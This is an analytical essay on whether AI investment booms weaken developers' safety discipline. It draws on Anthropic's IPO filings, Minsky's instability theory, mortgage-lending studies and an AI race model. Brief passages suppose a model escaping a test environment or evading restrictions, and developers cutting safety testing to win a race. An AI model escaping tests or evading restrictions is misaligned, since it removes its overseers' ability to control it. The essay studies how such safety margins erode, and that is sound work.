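# Do speculative investment booms erode safety discipline at AI developers?

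## What counts as an investment boom and as safety discipline

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before they release a model, they test it for dangerous abilities and for a tendency to act against instructions, largely under rules they wrote themselves. They are also at the center of one of the largest investment booms on record. Some people who follow the industry think the boom will weaken these rules, since a company whose investors expect enormous growth has strong reasons not to delay releases. Others think the opposite, since testing, security and research are expensive and rich companies can pay for them.

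An investment boom is a period when investors, expecting future profits, put money into a sector faster than its earnings grow. A developer has safety discipline if it follows its own safety rules when doing so takes time, costs money or weakens its market position. Investment is easier to measure than safety discipline, though neither is simple to measure.

### The money behind AI developers in late 2026

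Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the clearest view because it was the first major AI lab to sell shares to the public and had to disclose its finances. It listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. According to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), it offered 980 million shares at $83 each, and trading opened at $111.50, which valued the company at $2.01 trillion. Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the sale raised $81.3 billion. The previous record was the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June. By the close, the share price had fallen to about $97. ABC News put the company's closing value at roughly $1.75 trillion, while Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, put it at $1.3 trillion. Both figures use the same share price, so the difference presumably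 comes from different share counts.

Anthropic's revenue has grown about as fast as any company's ever has. It took in $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). The third quarter alone brought in almost $17 billion.

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half, but *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) points out that $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash charge. The company had issued notes that convert into shares, and as the shares became more valuable, so did the notes. Accounting rules record that increase as a loss, although the company pays out no cash. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) calculates that Anthropic was ahead by about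 $3.45 billion on a cash basis over the same months. In the third quarter, a $974 million operating profit turned into a $567 million operating loss. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes this mainly to $5 billion of computing capacity that Anthropic rented at short notice and high prices, plus a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

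Before the listing, Anthropic already held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, by Tully's count. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, puts the figure at $131 billion.

This has to be weighed against its promises to pay for computing, for which published figures differ by about a factor of two. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, led with $417 billion in future leases. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gave a maximum of $567 billion, and Mowshowitz wrote of roughly $800 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) put the total at $900.9 billion. These figures mostly count the same contracts in different ways and at slightly different dates.

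| Figure | What it counts | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $417 billion | Computing and infrastructure deals that start in 2026 or 2027 and run for 1 to 20 years | Hoffman and colleagues; Forlini |
| $542–567 billion | The same deals, plus $125–150 billion of capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031 | Forlini |
| $630 billion | Seven contracts for infrastructure services and equipment leases, 70% of the value non-cancellable | Tully |
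| About $800 billion | One analyst's total for the computing commitments in the October filing | Mowshowitz |
| $900.9 billion | All purchase and lease obligations in the amended filing of November 10, most of them for computing | EconoTimes |

Some commitments are less binding than others. *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the total at that time came with conditions or termination rights. The timing matters more than the total. About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion in all before the end of 2030. If revenue held at its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion a year, while its obligations from late 2027 to 2030 average about $117 billion a year. Revenue would therefore have to rise by roughly 70% to cover the computing contracts alone, unless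 Anthropic draws on its reserves or gets out of some of the deals.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has not listed its shares, so there is no comparable prospectus to read.

The large technology companies that own the data centers do most of the physical building. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects their own guidance for capital spending in 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. The total is $720–740 billion, nearly three times the level of two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after such spending, fell 70% in a year to about $62 billion, but all four still had some of their own earnings to spend. Anthropic relies much more on investors. It raised $65 billion in May and sold $81.3 billion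 of shares in November, and it lost about $1.3 billion from operations over the first nine months of the year. This comfortably meets the definition of an investment boom.

### Bubble or justified investment

"Bubble" is a narrower term than "boom". It implies that prices have risen beyond anything the underlying business can earn and must eventually fall. The Bank of England and the International Monetary Fund have warned of a possible AI bubble, and ABC News described nervousness among investors about the same possibility as Anthropic went ahead with its listing.

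The case for calling this a speculative boom starts with the fact that Anthropic's computing bills are largely fixed, while its customers mostly pay for what they use and can stop. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) presents this as the main risk. Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that much of its revenue "is not subject to long-term contractual commitments" (quoted in Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*). Based on the higher valuation, the company was worth about 26 times its annualized revenue at the close of its first day of trading, yet it told investors that it does not expect growth to continue at comparable rates.

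Critics also point to circular financing. Amazon, Google and Microsoft own stakes in Anthropic, buy its models, compete with it and hold $269 billion in contracts to supply it with computing (Rijo 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*). Amazon booked a $16.8 billion gain on its Anthropic holding in a single quarter. If Anthropic's growth disappointed, its backers would lose on both their shares and their sales.

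People who think the investment is sound point to revenue. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing. By the second quarter of 2026, it earned a little over two dollars. The number of customers paying more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900 in twelve months. Companies in earlier bubbles often had hardly any sales, unlike Anthropic. Even the third-quarter loss is ambiguous evidence, since a company that pays a premium for extra computers at short notice probably has more demand than it planned for.

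Nobody can know in December 2026 whether investors' expectations will prove right, but the question about safety does not depend on the answer. Suppose an executive must decide whether to hold back a finished model for two more months of testing. Investors have already paid for growth, the computing bills fall due whether or not the computers are earning anything, and a rival may win the customers. The executive has to estimate the opportunity cost of delay, meaning what the company gives up by waiting, from what people expect now. Whether those expectations turn out to be wrong by 2031 cannot affect that decision.

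Anthropic, at least, can afford to delay a release. It spent a little under $6 billion a month in the third quarter. Even a month with no revenue, which a delayed release would not cause, would use only about 5% of the cash it held before its listing. Any pressure it feels not to wait comes from the growth it has promised and the contracts it signed in expectation of that growth. At a conference in December 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Anthropic must order computing capacity years before it knows what revenue the capacity will bring. If it orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. He said the company therefore plans around a pessimistic growth scenario, near the 10th percentile. This reduces the risk of financial trouble but does not guard against unsafe models.

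Whether the boom is a bubble does matter for what happens afterwards. A crash would shrink budgets for safety work, and a company short of cash may skip tests for reasons unrelated to exuberance. The economist Hyman Minsky also looked for danger in good times, studying how calm years lead to risky borrowing.

### Safety discipline

The most important condition in the definition is that following the safety rules requires a sacrifice. A developer shows discipline when it runs its safety tests while a competitor's better model takes its customers. If it runs the same tests while waiting for a data center to come online, it has still followed its rules, but an observer learns little about its discipline because it gave up nothing to do so.

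Discipline is also different from safety. A company is disciplined if its safety rules, good or bad, affect what it does. A company can follow weak rules faithfully and still release something dangerous, and a careless company can avoid accidents for years by luck. Discipline is a narrower subject than safety and easier to study, because a company's conduct can be compared with its own published promises.

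Most of what outsiders see of a developer's safety work consists of formal controls, meaning policies, staff, committees, tests and reports. The main one is usually a safety framework, a published policy stating which model capabilities require which safeguards before training or release continues. Binding force is the power of any of these controls to stop or delay a profitable decision. Formal controls and binding force can move in opposite directions, and one would expect this especially during a boom. For example, a developer might double its testing staff but cut the testing period from eight weeks to two because the launch date is fixed. It would then have more formal controls but less binding force, and a count of employees and pages would show an improvement.

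Anthropic's prospectus illustrates the difference between having formal controls and being bound by them. The company disclosed in its amended filing that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The threshold concerns AI that dramatically speeds up progress, including progress in AI research itself, and meeting it triggers extra safety requirements. Writing down the threshold and telling investors about it are formal controls. But Mowshowitz identified AI that improves AI as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and noted that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. The revenue forecasts therefore depend on the same capability that triggers the extra requirements. If Anthropic gave up something it wanted after meeting the threshold, that would be evidence that the policy is binding.

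Mowshowitz thought the filing was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety." He may be right about the tone, but I would put little weight on it as evidence of conduct, because companies write prospectuses for investors and with lawyers reviewing them. Anthropic also stated in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it is a public benefit corporation, a US company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. That status, too, is only a formal control until someone has to give something up because of it.

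### Indicators

Outsiders mostly cannot see how strongly safety commitments bind a developer, so they have to infer it from indirect signs. They can sometimes observe the signs below, but any of them can mislead.

| Indicator | Bears on | Sign of erosion | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety staff and budget | Formal controls | A falling share of the company's total | Headcount grows with the company, and companies decide what to call safety work |
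| Policies, committees and published reports | Formal controls | Reports that come late, get thinner or stop | A long report may describe tests that nobody acted on |
| Testing time before release | Binding force | Less time for a model of equal or greater capability | Automated tests can do the same work faster |
| Rules loosened or tightened | Binding force | A rule relaxed shortly before it would have stopped something | The old rule may have been a bad one |
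| Releases stopped or delayed | Binding force | No stops, in spite of failed tests | Perhaps every model passed, or the shelved model was a commercial disappointment anyway |
| Vetoes overruled | Binding force | Executives release a model over the objections of safety staff | Outsiders seldom hear of it, and staff who expect to lose stop objecting |

Staff and budget are the easiest measures to find but the least informative, because a boom inflates them whatever happens to discipline. Testing time is more informative. It is part of the margin of safety, the slack a company keeps between normal operation and disaster, and a hurried company uses up that slack first. The strongest evidence is a release that a developer stopped when stopping it was plainly expensive, or a rule that it dropped when keeping it was about to become expensive. Both are informative mainly because of their timing.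 A count of overruled vetoes would be better still if it were available, but a count of zero could mean that executives always listen or that nobody bothers to speak up.

### The claim, and what would count against it

The claim to test is that abundant capital raises expectations of growth, and that those expectations and competition raise the opportunity cost of delay. According to this claim, managers then predictably let safety controls constrain their decisions less, even while the formal controls expand. Each step could fail separately. For example, managers might expect a fortune from the next model and still hold it back, perhaps because they think an accident would cost them more.

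Several findings would count against the claim. The most direct would be that developers repeatedly stopped or postponed valuable releases at the height of the boom, despite visible harm to their business. Another would be that safety rules grew stricter as funding grew, and that companies kept those rules once they became burdensome. A third would be that the best-funded developers followed their rules more faithfully than the least-funded.

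Safety discipline might also erode just as often in lean years. It may well be weak in that case, but the boom would not be the cause. Lack of cash, political pressure or habit would explain the record equally well, and cooling the investment would not help. This alternative is the hardest to rule out from the AI industry alone because frontier developers, unlike banks, crypto firms and older physical industries, have never been through a bust.

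## Minsky's account of how calm years shrink safety margins

Hyman Minsky (1919–1996), an American economist, argued that ordinary success produces financial crises, which the standard economic theory of his day did not explain. He argued that when nothing has gone wrong for years, lenders and borrowers give up protection that they turn out to need. He wrote about banks and factories, not engineering accidents, but his is the best-known theory of why good times would weaken a safeguard, and people worried about AI developers often cite it. How much of the theory applies to them depends on its details.

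### The hypothesis step by step

A company that borrows to buy a factory promises to pay fixed sums on fixed dates, while the income that should cover those payments is only a forecast. In *Can “It” Happen Again?*, Minsky (1982) called a borrower's expected income minus its promised payments the fundamental margin of safety. A second margin is how easily the borrower could raise new money if its income fell short.

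The process starts in an economy that is doing well but where people still remember a crisis. Lenders and borrowers therefore agree only to debts that the borrower could service in a bad year. Over the next several good years, borrowers repay without difficulty, and the ones who borrowed most do best. Bankers and business people conclude that the old margins were "too great." Minsky summarized this as "Success breeds a disregard of the possibility of failure," a line quoted by the Levy Economics Institute, where he spent his last years. People can reach this conclusion without being reckless, because all the evidence they are learning from comes from years that never tested the margins.

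Banks then lend more against the same income. The extra lending pushes up the price of assets, which encourages companies to build more of them. In Minsky's theory, investment also creates profits, because the workers who build factories spend their wages on other companies' goods. So the boom generates some of the income that makes the new debts look prudent.

Meanwhile, the mix of borrowers changes. Minsky sorted them into three grades:

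- A hedge borrower can pay both interest and principal out of income.
- A speculative borrower can pay the interest but has to take out new loans to repay the old ones.
- A Ponzi borrower cannot even pay the interest without borrowing more or selling something.

Ponzi finance is named after Charles Ponzi, who paid his depositors in Boston with money from later depositors, but in Minsky's sense it need not be fraudulent. A property company that pays dividends out of profits it expects to make next year is also engaged in Ponzi finance. An ordinary bank is engaged in speculative finance, because depositors can ask for their money long before the bank's loans fall due.

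In *The Financial Instability Hypothesis*, Minsky (1992) condensed the argument into two theorems. The first is that an economy is stable under some mixes of financing and unstable under others. It tends to recover its balance after a disturbance if most borrowers are hedge borrowers, but it amplifies disturbances if many are speculative or Ponzi borrowers. The second theorem is that long prosperity moves an economy from a stable mix to an unstable one.

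The collapse begins when interest rates rise or when some borrowers earn less than they expected. Speculative borrowers become Ponzi borrowers and have to sell assets to raise cash. When many sell at once, prices fall, companies stop investing, profits shrink and more borrowers fail to pay. Lenders reduce safety margins over years as they test what the market will accept, but Minsky noted that they can suddenly change their minds about how much debt is acceptable.

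Minsky's main evidence was American history after the Second World War. The country had no serious financial crisis for about twenty years, and households and companies slowly raised their debts, relative to income, to pre-Depression levels. Crises then threatened in 1966, 1970 and 1974–75. This history fits the theory well, but Minsky developed the theory with these events in mind, so they are not an independent test of it.

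### A project earning $10 million a year

Suppose a project earns $10 million a year. Its owner borrows at 6% interest and must repay a tenth of the original loan each year. In the first year, the owner must pay 16 cents for each dollar borrowed.

| Loan | Interest due | Principal due | Total due | What $10 million covers | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $50 million | $3 million | $5 million | $8 million | Everything, with $2 million to spare | Hedge |
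| $100 million | $6 million | $10 million | $16 million | The interest and $4 million of principal | Speculative |
| $200 million | $12 million | $20 million | $32 million | Part of the interest | Ponzi |

The owner with the $100 million loan has to find $6 million of new money in the first year. Even if the lender postpones all repayment of principal, the owner with the $200 million loan has to borrow $2 million to pay the first year's interest. That owner then pays interest on the new borrowing as well, and after ten years owes about $226 million. A lender would agree to this only if it expected the project's income to grow or someone else to buy the project for more.

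Suppose earnings fell to $8 million in the last recession. A lender who remembers this lends at most $50 million, because $8 million just covers the payments on that loan. After ten years of steady $10 million earnings, the lender treats that figure as reliable and offers $62.5 million, on which the owner owes exactly $10 million in the first year. The owner is still a hedge borrower and has never missed a payment, so nothing looks wrong from outside. But the $2 million margin is gone, and another recession like the last would leave the owner $2 million short.

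Borrowers can also move into a riskier category without doing anything. If the interest rate on these loans rose to 11% while the project earned as much as before, the owner with the $100 million loan would owe $11 million in interest alone and become a Ponzi borrower. The owner with the $50 million loan would owe $10.5 million in interest and principal and become a speculative borrower.

### Why people stop seeing the risk

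The economic historian Charles Kindleberger used Minsky's theory to organize the history of financial manias in *Manias, Panics and Crashes* (1978). His sequence starts with an outside shock, often a new technology, that opens up large profits. Rickard's *Minsky Cycle* sets out a popular version whose stages are disruption, boom, euphoria, profit-taking and panic. These stages are easy to recognize afterwards but hard to date while they last. An observer in December 2026 could place AI in either boom or euphoria, with no good way to tell which is right.

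Minsky used little psychology to describe how beliefs change, a step that later economists have studied more. Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny (2011), in *Neglected risks, financial innovation, and financial fragility*, modeled investors who ignore unlikely events altogether. Sethi (2010), in *Rationality and Fragility in Financial Markets*, summarized the consequence: financial firms issue too many securities that investors see as close substitutes for safe assets but that later turn out to be much riskier.

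*Neglected Risks* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2015) offers a second model of how investors come to ignore such events. In this model, people judge how likely a situation is by how typical the news is of that situation. A run of good news is typical of a healthy economy, so investors overestimate the chance that the economy is healthy. A few bad reports do not change their minds, because the news as a whole still fits a healthy economy, but after enough bad reports they change their beliefs radically. In Minsky's version, by contrast, lenders might be drawing sensible conclusions from a record that happens to be too short.

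Berger and Udell (2002) offered an organizational explanation in *The Institutional Memory Hypothesis and the Procyclicality of Bank Lending Behavior*. They proposed that a bank's loan officers become worse at their job as the last wave of bad loans recedes into the past, so lending standards slip. Officers who dealt with the defaults retire or get out of practice, and their replacements have never seen a default. Berger and Udell added that the managers who should discipline the loan officers, and the outsiders who should discipline the managers, may decline in the same way.

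These explanations suggest different remedies. If the problem is that people forget past failures, a company can keep its veteran staff and good records of those failures. If people misread runs of good news, veterans will misread them too, and a fixed rule that nobody can relax in good times would probably work better.

### Whether shareholders notice

People with money at stake might notice the danger even if managers do not. Baron and Xiong (2017), in *Credit Expansion and Neglected Crash Risk*, checked whether bank shareholders did, using data from 20 developed economies between 1920 and 2012. Shareholders are a good group to check because they lose heavily in a crisis, whereas governments usually protect depositors.

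The test relies on how share prices respond to known risks. If shareholders realize that rapid lending has made a crash more likely, they immediately pay less for bank shares, and those who buy at the lower price earn a higher return on average as compensation for the risk. If shareholders do not realize it, the shares stay expensive and later returns are poor.

Baron and Xiong measured credit expansion as the rise in bank lending relative to national income over three years. When it was one standard deviation higher, the chance that bank shares would lose more than 30% in a single quarter at some point in the next three years rose by 5.4 percentage points, from a base of 19.3%. Average returns over those three years should have been higher to make up for this. They were 11.4 percentage points lower. After the largest expansions, those above the 95th percentile of a country's own past, bank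 shares did 37.3% worse than short-term interest over three years. (This is a logarithmic figure. In ordinary terms, the shortfall is about 31%.)

Baron and Xiong concluded that shareholders were too optimistic, because an investor who enjoys risk might accept a low return but would hardly accept an expected loss. The lending figures were public throughout. The pattern also holds from 1950 to 2003, a period that excludes both the Great Depression and the 2008 crisis. Bank shares had typically risen faster than usual just before the peak, which would have reassured investors when the danger was greatest.

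This is good evidence that investors underestimate the risk of a crash during lending booms. It is weaker evidence for Minsky's explanation, because it does not show that a preceding calm made them optimistic. It is also little help in predicting when a crash will happen, since credit growth alone accounts for only about 13% of the variation in three-year returns.

Baron and Xiong argued that stricter corporate governance is unlikely to prevent banking crises entirely, because bankers who take the risks that lead to them are not acting against their shareholders' wishes. AI investors have even less reason to watch for disasters, because a bank's shareholders bear much of the loss when it fails, while a serious AI accident could mostly hurt people who own no shares in the company. A high share price is therefore poor evidence that a developer's models are safe.

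### From a lender's margin to a developer's

Applied to AI developers, Minsky's steps look roughly like this:

| Step | In lending | At an AI developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Margin of safety | Expected income above promised payments | Extra testing time, thresholds well below the dangerous level, overlapping safeguards |
| Good years | Borrowers repay | Releases cause no serious harm |
| Revised belief | Bankers and borrowers decide that margins were too great | Executives, and the safety staff who advise them, decide that the tests were excessive |
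| Thinner margin | More debt on the same income | Shorter tests, higher thresholds, fewer safeguards |
| Collapse | Forced sales and falling asset prices | A model does serious harm that the old margin would have prevented, and customers and governments suddenly lose trust |

Minsky's three grades of borrower also have rough counterparts among AI developers. A cautious developer releases only models that it can already test and contain. A less cautious one releases models with known gaps and counts on fixing them in use, much as a speculative borrower counts on the next loan. The equivalent of a Ponzi borrower would rely on a future, more capable model to solve the safety problems its current models create. This is only an analogy, since nobody can measure a safety gap in dollars. Still, it is useful to ask whether a developer's justification for releasing one model depends on the next one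 going well.

The AI case looks worse than Minsky's lending case in one respect. In his description of a loan negotiation, the business people are enthusiastic about the forecasts and the bankers are skeptical, and both sides have to change their minds before the margin shrinks. At an AI developer, the enthusiasts and most of the skeptics have the same employer, and the company can shorten a test without an outside lender's agreement.

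Institutional memory also works differently at AI developers, which have no equivalent of the 1929 crash to remember because no frontier model has yet caused a disaster on that scale. Their caution came mostly from argument and forecasts, and it is unclear whether that kind fades faster or slower than caution learned from losses. Rapid hiring could matter more. When a company doubles its staff in a year, at least half of its employees have been there less than a year, and they know the early debates about its rules only secondhand.

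### Twenty releases without a disaster

A bank with ten thousand loans sees some of them fail every year, so it has a fair idea of how often loans fail. A developer worried about catastrophe has far less to go on. Suppose it has made 20 major releases without a disaster, and suppose that each carried the same chance of one, *p*, independently of the others. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^20. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

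(1 − *p*)^20 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

At 95% confidence, the record therefore rules out only risks above about 14% per release, which is very weak assurance against a catastrophe. If the true risk were 5% per release, the developer would still have had a 36% chance of getting through all 20 releases without a disaster. Lowering the upper bound to 1% would take 299 clean releases.

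The 14% is not an estimate of the actual risk, which may be far lower. A developer's test results and expert judgment may justify much more confidence. But the clean record by itself gives managers almost no reason to relax a rule.

The record is even less informative because both the tests and the models can change. All 20 releases went through the old tests. If those took eight weeks, a developer that now tests for two weeks has no record of releases after such short testing. The calculation also assumes a constant risk, but the twenty-first model can do things the first could not, so early successes may be weak evidence about its safety. Better safeguards could offset any added risk, but it's impossible to tell from the clean record whether they have.

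Smaller failures are a better source of information than disasters because there are more of them. A developer that investigates every case in which a model evaded a restriction will learn about its safety margin much sooner than one that waits for a disaster.

### Debt and equity

Minsky's mechanism depends on debt, but AI developers raise most of their money by selling shares. Shareholders cannot demand repayment on a fixed date, so a developer that disappoints them does not default. Minsky wrote that the more a company relies on equity, the more likely it is to be a hedge borrower. The essay *minsky and the double tap* argues that the dot-com crash of the early 2000s caused large losses but no cascade of bankruptcies because investors had funded the companies with venture capital and share sales. It describes today's AI financing similarly, as mostly money from people who can afford to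 lose it. Baron and Xiong's results also fit this objection, since growth in lending predicted crashes in bank shares, while low dividend yields, a common sign of enthusiasm for shares, did not.

The main reply is that payments on long-term computing contracts act like debt service, since they fall due whether or not the company finds customers. By Minsky's standards, a company like Anthropic resembles a speculative borrower because it depends on growth or new funding to meet its later commitments.

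I think the reply is about half right. The contracts do create the pressure of a payment due on a fixed date. But a loan repayment pays for something the borrower already has, whereas a computing payment mostly buys capacity for the coming months, which the developer can use to serve customers with its existing models. Delaying a new model is expensive only to the extent that customers would leave or the computers would sit idle without it. Anthropic has large reserves, so it is far from having to sell assets to raise cash.

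The first half of Minsky's theory survives the objection. After years without trouble, people can conclude that their safety margins were too large, whether they are spending borrowed money or their own. Debt matters much more in the second half, where it forces everyone to sell at once and turns one company's trouble into a general collapse. An equity-funded developer could therefore lose its safety margin in the way Minsky describes without a financial crisis following.

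Economists who follow Minsky have mostly written about debt elsewhere in the AI industry. In *Minsky's Vision and the Coming AI-Induced Crash* (2026), Wray argued that the industry is repeating the practices that led to the 2008 financial crisis. Companies keep debts off their balance sheets in separate legal entities, chip makers invest in their own customers, and lenders advance borrowers the money they need to make their payments, which is Ponzi finance in Minsky's sense. Much of the collateral is chips that newer ones will soon displace. Wray expects a crash, perhaps around 2029.

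Wray's view of AI revenues already looks too pessimistic. He wrote that nobody believes AI will bring in massive revenues within the next few years, but Anthropic already has them. His account of the debts does not depend on that remark, and it is more worrying than the one in *minsky and the double tap*, which found the links to the banking system too weak for a freeze like that of 2008. Both accounts concern a financial crash. Neither Wray nor Papadimitriou (2026) discusses whether developers' safety controls weaken during the boom. Papadimitriou also applies Minsky to AI in *Macroeconomic Fragility Effects of Financial Innovation*, but mainly to examine how AI affects the stability of the financial system.

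### When the years are not calm

Minsky's sequence starts with quiet years, but in 2026 developers publicly disclosed several incidents involving their own models. Such incidents could stop the process by reminding everyone what the margins are for, though Minsky's own history suggests that this depends on how much they hurt. In 1966, 1970 and 1974–75, the Federal Reserve stepped in before a full crisis developed, and Minsky thought these rescues helped start the next boom. The Levy Economics Institute's *Minsky Crisis* concludes more generally that cushioning a crash rewards the behavior that caused it.

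*minsky and the double tap* argues that even a disaster can make people bolder if it turns out to be mild. Its example is lending after the pandemic. Few borrowers went bankrupt, largely because governments had spent so much to keep them solvent, and regulators now struggle to persuade bankers that their own skill was not the reason. An AI developer could make the same mistake. If a model escapes from a test environment and does little damage, the staff may conclude that their safeguards work, when the model just happened not to try anything worse.

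In the 2015 model by Gennaioli and colleagues, several bad reports may leave beliefs unchanged until one more shifts them sharply. A developer that followed this pattern would carry on through a series of incidents and then abruptly tighten its rules. One that learned from each incident in proportion to its seriousness would restore a little of its safety margin every time.

A theory that allows for both complacency and sudden alarm can fit almost any reaction, unless someone specifies beforehand how many incidents it takes to cause alarm. Nobody has done this for AI. It is more useful to check whether added precautions last. If a developer lengthens its tests after an incident and still runs the longer tests a year later, despite having no further trouble and a competitor ahead of it, the calm year has not shrunk its safety margin.

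## How competition for a larger prize lowers standards

In Minsky's account, lenders relax because nothing has gone wrong for years, but competition can lower standards even when everybody remembers the danger. A lender may suspect that a loan is bad and make it anyway, because a rival would otherwise win the customer. An AI developer may cut its testing short for the same reason. An investment boom could make both more common, since it funds more rivals and raises the value of beating them.

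### Subprime lenders in 387 American cities

The best measurements of this come from US mortgage lending before the 2008 crisis. Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven (2009), in *Credit Booms and Lending Standards*, used records of more than 50 million mortgage applications from 2000 to 2006. US law makes most lenders in metropolitan areas report every application and its outcome, so the records cover around 90% of mortgage lending. The three economists calculated the share of applications that lenders refused each year in each of 387 metropolitan areas. If that share falls and applicants are no more creditworthy than before, lending standards have fallen.

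They compared each area with itself over time, after removing changes common to the whole country and allowing for local incomes, unemployment, population and house prices. They measured the boom by the number of loan applications and competition by the number of lenders. They also separated prime lenders, whose customers mostly have good credit records, from subprime lenders, who specialize in riskier borrowers and refused about half of the applications they received.

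The table converts their main estimates into changes that are easy to picture.

| Change in a metropolitan area | Refusals by subprime lenders | Refusals by prime lenders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applications double | Down 2.1 percentage points | Up 1.7 points |
| The number of lenders doubles | Down 4.8 points | No clear change |
| House prices rise 10 points faster | Down 3.1 points | Down 1.5 points |
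| New lenders gain 10 points of market share | Down 1.5 points at established lenders | Down 0.2 points at established lenders |

Subprime lenders became less choosy where the boom was bigger and where they had more competitors. Prime lenders did not, and their refusals rose with applications, though this effect disappeared once the economists accounted for changes in who was applying.

The figures for new lenders come closest to showing the effect of competition, because they track how established lenders behaved when new ones entered the market. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues concluded that newcomers "forced" local lenders to cut their standards. The newcomers also paid less interest on their funds, 2.7% against 2.9% for established lenders.

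To check whether refusals fell only because applicants had improved, the economists used lenders' treatment of different kinds of applicants in 2000 to predict refusals in later years. Subprime lenders still refused fewer people than predicted where applications or competitors had multiplied. The records contain no credit scores, so this check is incomplete, but late payments also suggest that lenders had lowered their standards. In areas where lending had grown fastest from 2000 to 2004, late payments rose most over the next two years.

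In an early draft of this research, Dell’Ariccia, Igan and Laeven (2008) emphasized large new lenders "triggering declines in lending standards." The abstract of the journal version (Dell’Ariccia, Igan and Laeven, 2012) instead emphasizes growing demand for loans and does not mention new lenders. It adds that lenders in fast-growing areas paid less attention to how large a loan was relative to the applicant's income. This change does not amount to a retraction of the finding about competition, but the finding about the boom has clearly remained more prominent.

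That matters for AI because the usual explanation of the boom effect applies only to lending. A bank knows its own customers, but a new applicant may be someone another bank has refused, so it has reason to check new applicants. In a boom, many of them are first-time borrowers whom no bank has refused, so the average new applicant is a better risk and the bank can save money by checking less. An AI developer has no similar reason to check less, because a new model does not become less dangerous when more customers want it. The parallel with AI therefore has to rest mainly on competition, for which the mortgage evidence is weaker.

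### Selling the risk to someone else

Many lenders also sold their loans to investors soon after making them (securitization). If the borrower later defaulted, the investor lost the money. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues found that subprime lenders refused a smaller share of applicants in areas where mortgage lenders as a whole sold more of their loans. Where the share of loans sold within a year was ten percentage points higher, the refusal rate was 1.2 points lower before 2004 and 2.3 points lower from 2004 on.

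This could mean that lenders screened less because they would not bear the losses, or that investors happened to want loans from places where standards were already falling. Benjamin Keys, Tanmoy Mukherjee, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig tried to separate the two explanations by comparing borrowers just above and just below a credit score of 620. Lenders could sell loans to the higher group more easily, although a borrower with 621 is hardly different from one with 619. The higher group defaulted more often. Keys and his co-authors inferred that lenders had looked less carefully at loans they expected to sell.

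Ryan Bubb and Alex Kaufman disputed the inference. They traced the 620 line to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored mortgage companies, which advised lenders in their guidelines to examine applicants below it more closely. A lender that followed this advice would screen more carefully below 620 even for loans it meant to keep. The jump in defaults would then show that closer screening works, but would provide little evidence about securitization.

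Few people doubt that firms take less care over losses that fall on others, so the dispute is about how much securitization contributed. Models of AI competition differ mainly in how much of the loss falls on the firm that chose to hurry.

### A race between AI teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*, and each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

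A team gets 1 if it succeeds and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors call *e* enmity. It is 0 for a team that does not care who wins and 1 for a team that finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is. The *n* teams then choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*:

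- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so it gains *εse*/*μ*.
- Its AI is more likely to cause a disaster, which matters in the cases where it would have won anyway. This costs it *ε*/*n*.

Teams keep cutting safety until the gain from a further cut equals the loss, which happens at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If this value exceeds 1, they choose complete safety. The chance of a disaster is 1 − *s*. The table shows that chance for *μ* = 1, and the results when teams know more about each other.

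| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

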